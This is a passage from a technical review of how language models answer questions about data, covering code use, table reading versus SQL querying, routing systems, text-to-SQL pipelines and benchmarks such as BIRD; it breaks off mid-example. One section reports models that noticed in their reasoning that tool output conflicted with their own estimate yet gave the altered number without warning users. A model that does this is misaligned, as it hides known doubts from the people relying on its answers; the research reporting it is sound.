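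Bai and colleagues found that code helped substantially in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but very little in geometry, even after training. They explain that a geometry problem depends mainly on setting up the figure correctly, and that computation cannot fix a wrong setup.

### Weaker reasoning around the code

Access to code can make a model's explanation worse even when its final answer is right. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this "tool-induced myopia". In a typical case, the model tries many values numerically and reports the smallest result without proving that no smaller value exists.

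GPT-5 compared each model's solutions with and without code, on problems the model had answered correctly, and picked the one with fewer reasoning errors. The order of the two solutions was not fixed, since a fixed order might bias the choice. Across the seven models, GPT-5 preferred the solutions without code slightly more often, in 52.4% of comparisons. When it judged its own solutions, the figure was 56.0%. Claude Opus 4 was a clear exception, since its solutions with code won 58.6% of the comparisons, and o4-mini's two versions were about equal.

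With code, models made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more logical errors and unsupported assumptions. The more often a solution ran code, the worse it tended to do compared with its text-only version. The extra runs may not be the cause, because harder problems may require more of them.

A numerical search is a poor substitute for a mathematical proof, but this problem matters less when someone asks for a sales total, because adding up every row is the right method. The increase in unsupported assumptions matters more there, since the model still has to decide what "net" means.

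Fatahi Bayat and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4.1's prompt telling it to treat code and its results only as helpful hints. Its reasoning was preferred over that in its usual solutions with code in 52.7% of comparisons, but its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, which removed most of the accuracy benefit of having code.

### Wrong results that models accept

A model could in principle catch a wrong result by comparing it with its own estimate. Yang and colleagues tested this by secretly altering the interpreter's output. They scaled each number up or down by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the problems. Across 14 models, 35.5% of final answers used the altered number. The rate was 33.5% on problems the model could solve without a tool. Even when the factor was between about 2 and 101, models accepted 24.5% of the altered results.

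The models ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yang and colleagues did not run the interpreter test on the largest commercial models. Real interpreters rarely return altered numbers, but a faulty program or bad data can produce a plausible wrong result. The experiment suggests that many models would pass it on.

Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. When these models gave an altered number as their answer, their reasoning referred to a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Users would seldom have known about the conflict, because across all the models in the code and web search tests, only 4.2% of the answers that used altered information included a warning.

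Six models accepted 40.2% of the altered numbers when the interpreter returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. Instructing the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced the 40.2% rate to 30.4% and did not lower their accuracy when the interpreter was working properly.

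## Questions about tables: reading the rows or querying them

To answer a question about a table, a model first has to extract the numbers from the rows, whereas the word problems in the last section contained every number it needed. In tests on the same questions, reading the table in the prompt works well for short tables and cells full of prose, while querying it works well for long, tidy tables.

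### What more rows do to a reader

A model that reads a table can make a mistake on any row. If it handled each row correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get a 100-row total right about 90% of the time and a 1,000-row total right about 37% of the time. A query for the same total avoids this problem because the database engine doesn't skip rows.

In *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning*, Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with a database of athletes' medals taken from Wikipedia. One question asks how old Michael Phelps was when he won his most recent Olympic silver medal. The small tables averaged 54 words and the large ones 349. The models that wrote SQL received only the schema and example queries chosen to resemble each question.

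| Method | GPT-4o, small tables | GPT-4o, large tables | Gemini 1.5 Pro, small tables | Gemini 1.5 Pro, large tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer with chain of thought | 74.2% | 56.1% | 77.6% | 57.7% |
| Python with values copied from the table | 62.2% | 50.2% | 64.7% | 49.8% |
| SQL | 73.9% | 72.9% | 75.3% | 72.4% |

Both models date from 2024, and 349 words is tiny for a business table, so the drop for direct answers is weak evidence of how current models would do at that size. The Python row is more instructive. In that method, the model reads the table, copies the values it needs into a program and runs it. Python then calculates correctly with whatever the model copied, even if a value is wrong or the list is incomplete. Running code therefore protects against the effects of table size only if the code works on the stored data.

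The test may have favoured SQL slightly, because the researchers produced the correct answers by running queries on the same database.

Kulkarni and colleagues also changed some of the facts in the tables. GPT-4o's accuracy with chain of thought fell from 69.9% on the original facts to 48.5% on the altered ones, while its accuracy with SQL fell only from 71.6% to 68.7%. With chain of thought, GPT-4o probably used some of the athletes' real results from memory instead of those in the table, whereas a query returns what the database contains.

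### Which questions suffer most

Some questions are much more sensitive to table size than others. Wang, Gan and Qi (2026), in *TABLEROUTE*, gave whole Wikipedia tables to GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all from 2024. They compared tables of up to 2,048 tokens with tables of more than about 6,000:

| Most demanding operation in the question | Accuracy on short tables | Fall on long tables |
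|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value | 78.5% | 9.8 points |
| Sorting | 78.1% | 13.3 points |
| Filtering rows | 77.9% | 16.9 points |
| Aggregation, such as a count or total | 74.7% | 29.8 points |
| Arithmetic on values | 88.9% | 36.3 points |

The arithmetic figure is rough because it is based on about a hundred cases. But the pattern makes sense, because a lookup needs one row regardless of the table's size, while a total may need every row.

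Wang and colleagues then forced the same three models to use one method for every question. On a set of mostly short tables, reading scored 75.2% and querying 64.6%. On a set of mostly long tables, reading scored 41.0% and querying 59.5%.

Querying was also five points less accurate on the longer tables. Kulkarni and colleagues are right that a correct query stays correct when the table grows, but one can be harder to write for a larger table, which may contain more spellings of the same name and more odd entries.

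Wang and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers at each of three table sizes. The most common cause overall was misinterpreting the table or the question, such as by choosing the wrong column or misreading a condition. This accounted for 44% of the failures on short tables, 31% on long ones, and 52% on tables too big for the context window, where a program has to find the answer. Queries therefore let models answer questions about tables they can't read in full, but don't prevent errors of interpretation.

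### Newer models and longer inputs

Newer models can read far more than 6,000 tokens, but they still lose accuracy as the input grows. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this with long collections of short texts, each with a date and a user ID. The model has to sort the texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews, and answer questions about the whole collection, like which category is the most common or how the mix changed after a certain date.

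As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.9 to 62.4 and GPT-5's from 85.6 to 46.4. The scoring is more lenient than plain accuracy because a numerical answer that is off by k gets 0.75^k of a point. A count off by one gets 0.75, and a count off by five gets 0.24.

The researchers also ran an easier version in which each text came with its correct category. This is close to a database question, since the model mostly has to find the rows with a given label and count them. The labels raised the four tested models' scores by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so the models' main difficulty was finding and counting the texts. A short query can do both exactly once the labels exist.

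More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5-nano gained from a higher reasoning setting on short inputs, but hardly at all beyond 64,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran out of reasoning tokens on 45% of the questions and returned nothing. GPT-5.2 often declined to answer at that length, which is at least easier to notice than a wrong count. It attempted only 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right.

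Bolourani, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TableRouter*, separated finding the rows from using them. They gave three small models exactly the rows that determined the answer to each of 45 questions, nearly all of them counts. They then repeated the test with statistics that ordinary software had computed from those rows:

| Model | Rows only | Rows and computed statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 71.1% |
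| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.7% | 93.3% |

The improvement is unsurprising because the statistics sometimes included the answer. The more relevant result here is that the newer Qwen model, from 2026, scored more than twice as high as the older one on the same rows, so results from 2024 models probably exaggerate how badly current models read tables.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may well read 128,000 tokens more reliably than Gemini 3 Pro did. But many business tables are larger than that. A shop's table of 50,000 orders would take up 500,000 tokens at about ten tokens a row.

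Giving the model only some of the rows doesn't solve this. Bolourani and colleagues use the example of a table of 48,213 car listings and a question about the average price of Toyotas made after 2015. The table has 1,284 such cars, far more than fit into a 2,000-token prompt, so a model that reads a selection of them can only report the average of those it reads.

### Where queries lose

A query can work only with what the table makes explicit. Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Same Content, Different Representations*, tested how much this matters by giving models the same information in two forms: ordinary tables, and versions with some of the columns rewritten as sentences in a single text column. In one table of suppliers, each account balance was moved from its own column into a written description, so a query for the ten suppliers with the highest balances had no column to sort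 by.

| System | Method | Ordinary tables | Tables with text cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan | Writes SQL | 69.6% | 24.1% |
| Simple SQL generator | Writes SQL | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | Reads | 45.4% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reads | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| Weaver | Combines both | 62.2% | 57.7% |

XiYan, a text-to-SQL system that generates several candidate queries and picks one, scored 25.0% on tables with text cells and at least 100 rows. GPT-4o, reading the same kind of tables, scored 27.1%, and Weaver scored highest at 35.4%. Both querying and reading therefore work poorly on long tables full of prose. On ordinary tables of that length, SQL scored 62.9% and GPT-4o 28.9%.

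The sentences came from templates, so a programmer who had seen them could have written a pattern to extract each balance. Real notes are less regular. In a shop's records, one clerk might write "gave Ana 20 back" and another "refund, £20, see May". A programmer writing a SQL pattern has to anticipate each wording, but a model that reads the notes can interpret both.

Missing schema information causes a similar problem. To write a query, the model has to name the right column, and a header such as "c7" doesn't show what the column contains. A model reading the rows may recognise the contents as dates or prices. Zhang and colleagues found that SQL systems lost more accuracy than systems that read the rows on tables with incomplete schemas. But the clean and incomplete tables came from different benchmarks with different questions, so the incomplete schemas may not explain the whole loss.

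Questions of judgement are harder still, because no column holds the answer. A restaurant owner who asks which dishes customers like best needs someone to interpret the reviews. A SQL search for "delicious" would miss "I would come back just for the carbonara" and wrongly count "the risotto was hardly delicious" as praise.

Long conversations are difficult for the same reason. Bertsch and colleagues asked about events in transcripts of role-playing games, such as how many spells the players cast. GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when it used a keyword search tool and code than when it read the whole transcript. Players might discuss one spell for several minutes or revise an event afterwards, so listing or counting the matching lines doesn't give the answer.

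### SQL or Python

The programming language also affects the result. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from government open data, with tables that average about 210,000 rows. On 145 questions with text answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 54.5% writing Python and 24.1% writing SQL. GPT-4o scored 30.3% with Python and 14.5% with SQL.

The SQL queries had more syntax errors than the Python programs and more often used the wrong columns. One plausible reason is that a Python program can clean a messy file in small steps. It can turn the text "1,234,567" into a number, convert the dates, then select the rows and add them up. SQL can do most of this, but often in a single nested statement, and the functions for dates and text differ between database systems.

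The comparison may overstate Python's advantage. The benchmark's correct answers came from Python programs that people had checked, and an answer had to match exactly. Some questions also asked for output in a form natural to Python, such as a list of tuples. The result concerns downloaded files, so it isn't a reason for a company with a well-kept database to abandon SQL.

Python often failed as well. Hasegawa and colleagues analysed the errors of a Python-writing system that could revise its own code. Missed conditions caused 32.4% of the errors. A population table, for example, may have separate rows for men, women and the total, so a program that adds up all three rows will count everyone twice. Faulty conversions, such as misread dates and numbers left as text, caused another 23.2%. On the full set of individual questions, including requests for charts, the system scored 53.4% with Claude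 Sonnet 4.6, 50.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48.9% with GPT-5.1.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did not write better code when its prompt included more sample rows. Its score without the revising system fell from 30.8% to 27.5% when the number of rows rose from 10 to as many as 200. A compact description of each column, such as a list of its categories, raised the score to 36.0%.

### Choosing a method for each question

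Each method has its strengths, so a system can choose between them for each question, which engineers call routing. Wang and colleagues' TableRoute system routes by a fixed rule. The researchers first measured how large a table each model could read reliably. They sorted practice questions by table size into groups of at least 50, then extended each model's range one group at a time until they could no longer be 95% confident that its accuracy was within ten points of its accuracy on small tables.

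For lookups and filters, the range ended at between 4,096 and 4,608 tokens, depending on the model. It was shorter for questions that involve sorting, totals or arithmetic. TableRoute then applies three rules:

1. If the table is within the range, the model reads all of it.
2. If the table is larger but fits into the context window, the system cuts it down to the relevant rows and columns, and the model reads those.
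3. If the table doesn't fit, the model writes a query.

On the test tables, most of which were long, TableRoute scored 67.6%, compared with 61.3% for always cutting the table down and 59.5% for always querying. A simpler version that looked only at the table's length kept much of the benefit. With the newer GPT-5-mini, it scored 68.5%, compared with 69.6% for the full TableRoute. Choosing a successful method whenever one existed would have scored 76.2%, so routing could still improve.

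Letting the model choose the method is less dependable. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.1% on the long tables when it always read them and 60.4% when it decided whether to read, reduce or query them. Running several methods and picking one of the answers reached 62.0%, but used about four times as many tokens as reading alone.

Bolourani and colleagues built a similarly named system, TableRouter, which looks for words in the question that suggest a calculation. If it finds them and can match the question to the table's columns, ordinary software computes statistics over the whole table and the model reads the results. Otherwise the model reads the most relevant rows. On a set of lookup questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.8% with rows alone and 64.0% with a policy that favoured statistics. On questions from a database benchmark, it scored 24.7% with rows alone and 35.5% with the statistics policy. With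 TableRouter, it scored 75.9% on the lookups and 34.5% on the benchmark questions, close to the better policy each time. Because TableRouter depends on wording, an unusual phrase can lead it to use the wrong method.

### Programs that call a model

Routing doesn't help with questions that need both judgement about every row and an exact total. For these, a program can call a model on small pieces of the data and combine the replies in code.

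Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, applied this to long inputs of any kind. Their system stores the input as a Python variable and gives the model only its length and its opening. The model writes code that inspects parts of the input, splits it up, and sends the pieces to further model calls. Python keeps the replies in variables, so the main model never has to hold the whole input in its context window.

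The researchers tried this with GPT-5 on 50 Oolong questions, each with an input of about 131,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 44.0 when it read the input directly, 36.0 when it wrote code that couldn't call a model, and 56.0 when its code could call GPT-5-mini, at about three times the average cost of reading. With only 50 questions, the gap between 44 and 36 could be due to chance. But the researchers also saw that another model had to classify the texts by keywords when its code couldn't call a model, which fits the lower score.

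The gains were much larger on 20 questions that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a list. The F1 score, which penalises both missing and extra entries, was 0.1 for reading, 43.9 for code alone, and 58.0 for code with model calls. It reached 76.0 when the called models could also write code and make their own calls, down to a third level.

*SEMA-SQL* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a question into a query combining ordinary database operations with model calls. The system can join a customer called "International Business Machines" to a sale recorded under "IBM", which SQL's exact matching would miss. It can also judge the tone of a review or supply a fact missing from the database.

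On 120 questions, SEMA-SQL scored from 76.7% with the open-weight model Qwen3 to 89.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Plain text-to-SQL scored between 25.0% and 34.2% with the same models and two others. The gap is mostly due to the researchers' choice of questions, which need knowledge or judgement beyond the database.

These queries reintroduce the risks of direct answers. One question asks how many pupils took a test at schools in counties with more than two million people. The database doesn't contain county populations, so SEMA-SQL proceeds as follows:

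1. A model states the population of each county.
2. The query keeps the counties above two million.
3. It joins their schools to the test records.
4. It adds up the test takers.

The database engine performs the last three steps exactly, but on figures the model wrote from memory. If the model puts a county of 1.9 million at 2.1 million, the total wrongly includes every test taker in that county, and no error message appears. Wrong facts from the model made 4.1% of the answers wrong with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.1% with Qwen3. These facts caused more than a third of all errors for each of the four models tested.

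SEMA-SQL sometimes avoids model calls by writing the model's knowledge into the query as fixed text. For a question about schools in the San Francisco Bay Area, it replaced 57 calls with a list of nine counties. Lin and colleagues present this as a successful optimisation, but the list has Santa Cruz where the usual nine-county definition has Napa. Someone who knows California could spot the mistake by reading the query. The county populations the query uses are harder to check, because the model supplies them while the query runs and they never appear in the query's text.

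## How a question becomes SQL, and how often the SQL is wrong

A company database can have hundreds of tables, and the person asking a question seldom knows which ones hold the answer. A text-to-SQL system has to find the right tables, work out how they relate and write a query. On BIRD, one of the most common text-to-SQL tests, the leading systems of 2026 answer about four in five questions correctly. Scores are much lower when a question depends on a company's own rules or needs clarifying first.

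### Finding the right columns and values

Developers usually split the task into steps, each with its own prompt or model call. *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) works through an example that includes most of these steps. A user asks which three product categories had the highest percentage of orders from California customers "shipped late in 2023". The database has tables of orders, customers and products.

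The system begins with schema linking, picking out the tables and columns the query will need. Here they include each customer's state, each product's category, and each order's shipping date and required date. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that this step cuts thousands of columns to a shortlist, and that a large company's systems can have millions. If the shortlist leaves out a necessary column, later steps can't use it. If it includes two similar columns, such as an order date and a shipping date, the model may use the wrong one.

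Some developers skip this step. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese company Ant Group that has no elaborate schema linking, because its developers expected generating more queries to be enough.

The next step is to find out how the database records the things the question mentions. The schema lists a state column but doesn't show whether California appears as "California" or "CA". A query that uses the wrong one runs normally but finds no orders. Agentar-Scale-SQL indexes all the text values in the database beforehand and retrieves those closest to the keywords in the question. PV-SQL instead lets the model run up to five small queries to look at sample rows. In the example, the first query showed that states appear as two-letter codes. The second returned some shipping dates next to the required dates, and the model concluded that "late"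 meant shipped after the required date.

The sample queries raised PV-SQL's score with GPT-4o from 62.1% to 65.1% on BIRD's public development questions. But a few sample rows can mislead. The first query returned at most five states, so it could have missed a handful of customers entered under "Calif.". The model also can't tell from the data what the user meant, since "shipped late in 2023" could mean shipped near the end of the year rather than behind schedule.

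### Drafting, running and repairing the query

The model drafts the query from the question, the schema, the notes on stored values and often a few solved examples. In the California example, its draft joined the three tables, kept the California customers and calculated the percentage of late orders in each category, but left out the restriction to 2023 and the limit to three categories.

The database engine then runs the draft and returns either rows or an error message. After an error, the model tries again. *Dial* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that should be easy to repair. Agentar-Scale-SQL had to list the ten best-paid employees from an Oracle database and ended its query with LIMIT 10, which is MySQL syntax. Oracle rejected the query because it expects FETCH FIRST 10 ROWS ONLY.

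The draft in the California example would have run without an error, so an error message could not have revealed its omissions. PV-SQL also checks the query against simple rules. For example, "top 3" in a question requires a sort and a limit of three, and a year in the question must appear in the query. These rules caught both omissions, and the model wrote a new version, which was equivalent to this:

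```sql
SELECT products.category,
       100.0 * SUM(CASE WHEN orders.ship_date > orders.required_date
                        THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) / COUNT(*) AS percent_late
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.id
JOIN products ON orders.product_id = products.id
WHERE strftime('%Y', orders.order_date) = '2023'
  AND customers.state = 'CA'
GROUP BY products.category
ORDER BY percent_late DESC
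LIMIT 3;
```

The CASE expression gives each late order a 1 and every other order a 0, so the sum of these values is the number of late orders. The query passed all the checks, but it selects orders by the date the customer placed them. If the user meant shipments made in 2023, it wrongly leaves out an order placed in December 2022 and shipped late, in January 2023. The rule required only that "2023" appear somewhere in the query.

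Repairs can also introduce errors. Tian and Zhang report that their repairs fixed 90.8% of the rule violations but broke previously satisfied rules at a rate of 8.7%. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) also describes cases in which further attempts made a correct query wrong. The kind of check matters too. When Tian and Zhang replaced their rules with a language model's judgement, accuracy on BIRD fell from 65.1% to 59.1%, below the 61.8% they got without any checking or repair.

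### Choosing among several queries

Many systems write several queries for the same question and pick one. In the simplest method, self-consistency, the system runs them all, groups them by result and takes a query from the largest group. If each query is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least three out of five will be right 83.7% of the time, so the most common result is more reliable than a single query.

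Queries from the same model often contain the same mistake. If the model reads "late in 2023" as "near the end of 2023" every time, all five queries will return the same wrong answer.

Agentar-Scale-SQL tries to reduce this problem by using different models and prompts. It generates 17 queries, nine with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 and eight with a smaller model trained on BIRD. After repairs, it keeps one query for each distinct result. Another trained model then compares these queries in pairs, and the query that wins the most comparisons becomes the answer. A correct query can therefore win even if most of the 17 were wrong, but selection can't help if all of them were. Leaving out the smaller model's eight queries lowered accuracy by 4.89 points, more than any other change the researchers reported.

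### What Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0 test

A text-to-SQL benchmark supplies databases, questions and, for each question, a reference query presumed correct. The usual score is execution accuracy, the share of generated queries that return the same result as the reference query on the test database.

Spider, from 2018, has 10,181 questions about 200 databases. It mainly tests whether a system can write complex queries for databases it hasn't seen.

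BIRD, from 2023, has larger and messier databases. According to its website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, it contains 12,751 questions about 95 databases in more than 37 professional fields, with 33.4 GB of data, often in their original irregular formats.

BIRD also supplies hints, which it calls external knowledge. One question about loans comes with the hint that the account type must be the owner, which a system can turn into the condition `account.type = 'OWNER'`. In the website's 2024 results, ChatGPT scored 39.3% with hints and 26.8% without, and a system based on IBM's Granite model scored 67.9% and 57.1%. Most BIRD scores include the hints, so they measure how well a system does when it is given the relevant definition for each question, which a shop owner asking about net sales is unlikely to provide.

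Spider 2.0, from 2024, is closer to a data analyst's work at a large company, with bigger schemas, outside tools to use and documentation to consult. One version, Spider 2.0-Lite, has 547 questions for six database systems. The Spider 2.0 team publishes only some of the answers, so developers must submit their results for scoring. *Spider-2.0-Lite*, a table published by Interfaze, puts the company's own model first with 52.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 second with 50.6%. Interfaze has a commercial interest in the ranking, but scores near 50% suggest that the task is still much harder than BIRD.

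### Accuracy on BIRD since 2023

These are some notable scores on BIRD's hidden test set, all with hints:

| Date | System | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | GPT-4 | 54.89% |
| July 2024 | Distillery, using GPT-4o | 71.83% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra SQL training | 76.13% |
| November 2025 | Agentar-Scale-SQL | 81.67% |
| June 2026 | Gemini-SQL2 | 80.04% |
| August 2026 | Top of the leaderboard | about 82% |
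| | Data engineers and database students | 92.96% |

Accuracy rose by 17 points in the first year and by only about 10 in the next two. The best systems still get around 18% of the questions wrong, compared with 7% for people. Errors in the benchmark make these figures less exact than they look.

The table mixes single trained models with more elaborate pipelines. BIRD has a separate track for single models, which excludes such pipelines but allows self-consistency (Pourreza and Kubik, *A new top score*, 2025). Google's 76.13% was the best score on that track, while Agentar-Scale-SQL competed without those limits. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* repeats Google's statement that Gemini-SQL2 came first. Agentar-Scale-SQL already had a higher score, so the statement probably refers to the single-model track. Google's chart also showed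 about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. *ReToolSQL* (2026) notes that pipelines which generate many queries score well but cost more and are more complicated to run.

Averages also don't show how much accuracy depends on the difficulty of the question. *LuthorSQL* (2026) reports that a small model scored 77.2% on the 949 questions BIRD labels as simple, 64.9% on the 555 moderate ones and 43.5% on the 285 challenging ones.

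Scores on the public development questions are often lower than scores on the hidden test set, so the two are not comparable. LuthorSQL scored 8.64 points higher on the test set than on the development questions, and its developers could not explain the gap. On the development questions, GPT-4 scored 46.35% in 2023 and Agentar-Scale-SQL scored 74.90%.

### Results for newer models

Zhu and colleagues trained a model called ReViSQL-K2.6 specifically to write SQL. On a benchmark that experts had corrected, it scored higher than the 92.96% that people scored on the original BIRD. These scores come from different benchmarks, so they do not directly compare the model with people on the same questions. ReViSQL-K2.6 took the most common result of 16 queries, at a cost of $0.56 per question. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s and cost about seven to eight times as much.

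Sarı's *AIM-Text-to-SQL Benchmark*, published in November 2026, reports results for 83 models on 759 BIRD questions. Each model had to choose the right database from 11 and received no hints, but it could run queries before giving its final one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.8%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 (86.4%), Gemini 4 Argon (78.6%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (65.1%).

These figures aren't directly comparable with the BIRD scores above. They exclude questions for which the model chose the wrong database, as well as 236 questions whose reference queries a panel of five models judged faulty. Excluding wrong database choices matters little for a leading model. Fable 5.2 made only seven in the remaining 523 questions, and counting them as errors would lower its score to 85.3%. Excluding the disputed questions can matter more. Including them lowers Claude Sonnet 5's score from 38.5% to 31.1%. The models also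 ran in different software and answered different sets of questions, so the ranking is only approximate.

Hints still helped in this test. They raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash from 67.5% to 76.2%, the only case Sarı tried.

### Causes of wrong queries

Tian and Zhang sorted the failures of six models on BIRD into three groups, and then measured how much PV-SQL reduced each one:

| Cause | Share of errors | Reduction with PV-SQL |
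|---|---|---|
| The model misread the database, for example by searching for "California" instead of "CA" | 41.3% | 42% |
| It understood the task but wrote the wrong SQL | 33.9% | 19% |
| It misread the question | 24.8% | 6% |

By this count, about two thirds of the errors came from misunderstanding the database or the question. A model that looks at the data can correct many of its misreadings of the database, but it can seldom tell from the data which of two meanings the user intended. If the reductions apply to the same mix of errors, misread questions would rise from 25% of the errors to about 31% of those that remain.

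GPT-4o did the sorting and was right in 88 of the 100 cases the researchers checked by hand, so the shares are estimates. The six models were older or small, and the mix may differ for the leading models of late 2026.

Current models still misread databases, even for easy questions. Sarı asked eight of them which state Mercer University is in. Two searched for every institution with "Mercer" in its name, so their results also included Mercer County Community College in New Jersey.

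### Private business rules

BIRD's hints are a sentence or so long and apply directly to the question. A company's rules are usually in longer documents, and many questions depend on several rules. Comparing revenue growth between two financial years, for example, requires knowing when the company's year starts, what it counts as revenue and how it groups its products.

*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,066 questions based on real requests in one company setting, covering finance, treasury, human resources and other areas. Experts wrote the reference queries, identified the rules each one required and put those rules into a longer document with other business material. The documents average about 3,400 to 6,100 tokens, depending on the subject, so they fit easily into a context window. Of the questions, 96% need knowledge that is in neither the question nor the schema.

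The researchers gave each system the question and schema alone, then added either the full document or just the relevant rules. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can run a query and revise it:

| | Question and schema | With the full document | With only the relevant rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.8% | 15.9% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.8% | 11.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 5.7% | 12.6% | 16.3% |
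| Claude Code, 212 sampled questions | 6.1% | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Human experts, same 212 questions | 33.5% | 46.2% | 84.0% |

Finding the right rules in a document is only part of the difficulty. Giving the experts only the relevant rules raised their accuracy from 46.2% to 84.0%, but doing the same for Claude Code raised its accuracy by less than six points. The models apparently had trouble turning a rule into SQL even when they were given the rule. The reference queries are long, averaging 389 tokens. With the relevant rules, Claude Code scored 33.8% on the shortest group of queries and 10.4% on the longest.

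The eight systems averaged almost zero on the finance questions, which make up a third of the benchmark. The experts missed only 34 of the 212 sampled questions, so if finance made up a third of the sample, they got at least half of the finance questions right. Still, the systems might have failed so uniformly partly because they didn't know some convention for presenting the results.

Liao and colleagues also examined 982 wrong queries by Qwen 3.6 Max. The main error in 54.6% of them was a wrong filter, such as a missing condition or an incorrect category code. In another 14.4%, it was the wrong scope, such as the wrong reporting period or business unit. More than two thirds of the queries therefore failed mainly because they selected the wrong data. Mistakes in grouping or combining the figures accounted for another 10.0% of the failures.

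### Differences between database systems

Most text-to-SQL benchmarks use SQLite, a small free database system, but companies use many others, each with its own dialect of SQL. *UNIQL* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested how the dialect affects accuracy, using BIRD's 1,534 development questions with the same data and equivalent reference queries in 16 dialects. Each of the 13 models tested received the dialect's name, the schema and the question, without hints, and had one attempt.

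Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 54.6%. It scored 63.8% in Oracle's dialect, 59.8% in SQLite's and 37.7% in the dialect of Teradata, a system for large data warehouses. It answered only 20.1% of the questions correctly in all 16 dialects. Of the questions it answered correctly in SQLite, it answered 33.7% correctly in all the other dialects too. The researchers suggest that models do well in Oracle's dialect because there are so many public examples of it.

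A system that can run and repair its queries should do better than this, because the wrong dialect often produces an error message, as LIMIT did in Oracle. But some differences produce no error. In PostgreSQL, 1/2 is 0, because dividing two whole numbers discards the remainder, while in MySQL it is 0.5. A query that calculates a return rate by dividing returned orders by all orders could therefore work in MySQL but give 0% in PostgreSQL.

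### Ambiguous questions and follow-ups

In all the tests so far, the system had to answer without asking the user anything. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can clear up an ambiguous request and then handle a follow-up. Its main set has 600 tasks, of which 410 are reporting questions and 190 change the database. The first part of a task contains about four ambiguities on average. The researchers added most of them by using vague phrases such as "elderly people" or by removing a definition from the documentation. Another language model plays the user, answering clarifying questions and making the follow-up request only if the first part succeeds.

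In conversation mode, the model can ask the user a limited number of questions and gets one chance to correct a failed query. In agent mode, it has a budget to spend on reading documentation, exploring the database, asking the user questions or submitting queries.

| Model and mode | First part | Both parts | Both parts, reporting questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, conversation | 25.0% | 16.3% | 12.4% |
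| GPT-5, conversation | 14.5% | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5, agent | 29.2% | 17.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, agent | 27.8% | 12.7% | 8.1% |

These scores don't establish Huo and colleagues' conclusion that follow-ups are noticeably harder than first requests. In agent mode, GPT-5 solved the first part of 175 tasks, then solved the follow-up in 102 of them, or 58%. Those 175 were probably the easier tasks, but most of the failures happened before the follow-up.

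GPT-5 seems to have struggled in conversation mode because it didn't ask the right questions. The researchers gave it the clarifying conversations that two more successful models, Qwen-3-Coder and o3-mini, had held with the simulated user. GPT-5 wrote the final queries from these conversations, and its success rate improved significantly.

The low scores probably exaggerate how often a current model would fail in ordinary use, because the models tested date from 2025, the budgets were tight, and few everyday questions contain four separate ambiguities. The simulated user seems a reasonable substitute for a person, at least for comparing models. When human experts replaced it on 100 tasks, the seven models' success rates correlated at 0.84 with those from the simulation.

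In agent mode, 61% of the models' actions were submitting a query or asking the user a question, even though these were the two most expensive actions. The models spent comparatively little effort looking through the schema and documentation first.

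## What text-to-SQL scores measure

A score of 82% on BIRD means that 82% of a system's queries returned the same result as the reference query that an annotator wrote. A wrong query can return that result by luck, and a correct one can fail to match because the annotator made a mistake. Researchers have found many cases of both in BIRD and Spider 2.0. When they re-tested 16 systems on corrected BIRD questions, most scored higher, so annotators' mistakes had probably lowered their scores more than lucky matches had raised them.

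### How execution accuracy goes wrong

Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, write out the scoring rule for a generated query P, a reference query Q and a test database D:

score(P, Q, D) = 1 if P(D) and Q(D) contain the same set of rows, and 0 otherwise

P(D) is the table that P returns when it runs on D. Execution accuracy is the average score over all questions. Because BIRD compares sets, repeated rows and row order don't affect the score, so a query that lists the five best-selling products in the wrong order passes.

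The shop from the first section shows how luck can help a wrong query. Suppose the question is "How many orders have we refunded?"

```sql
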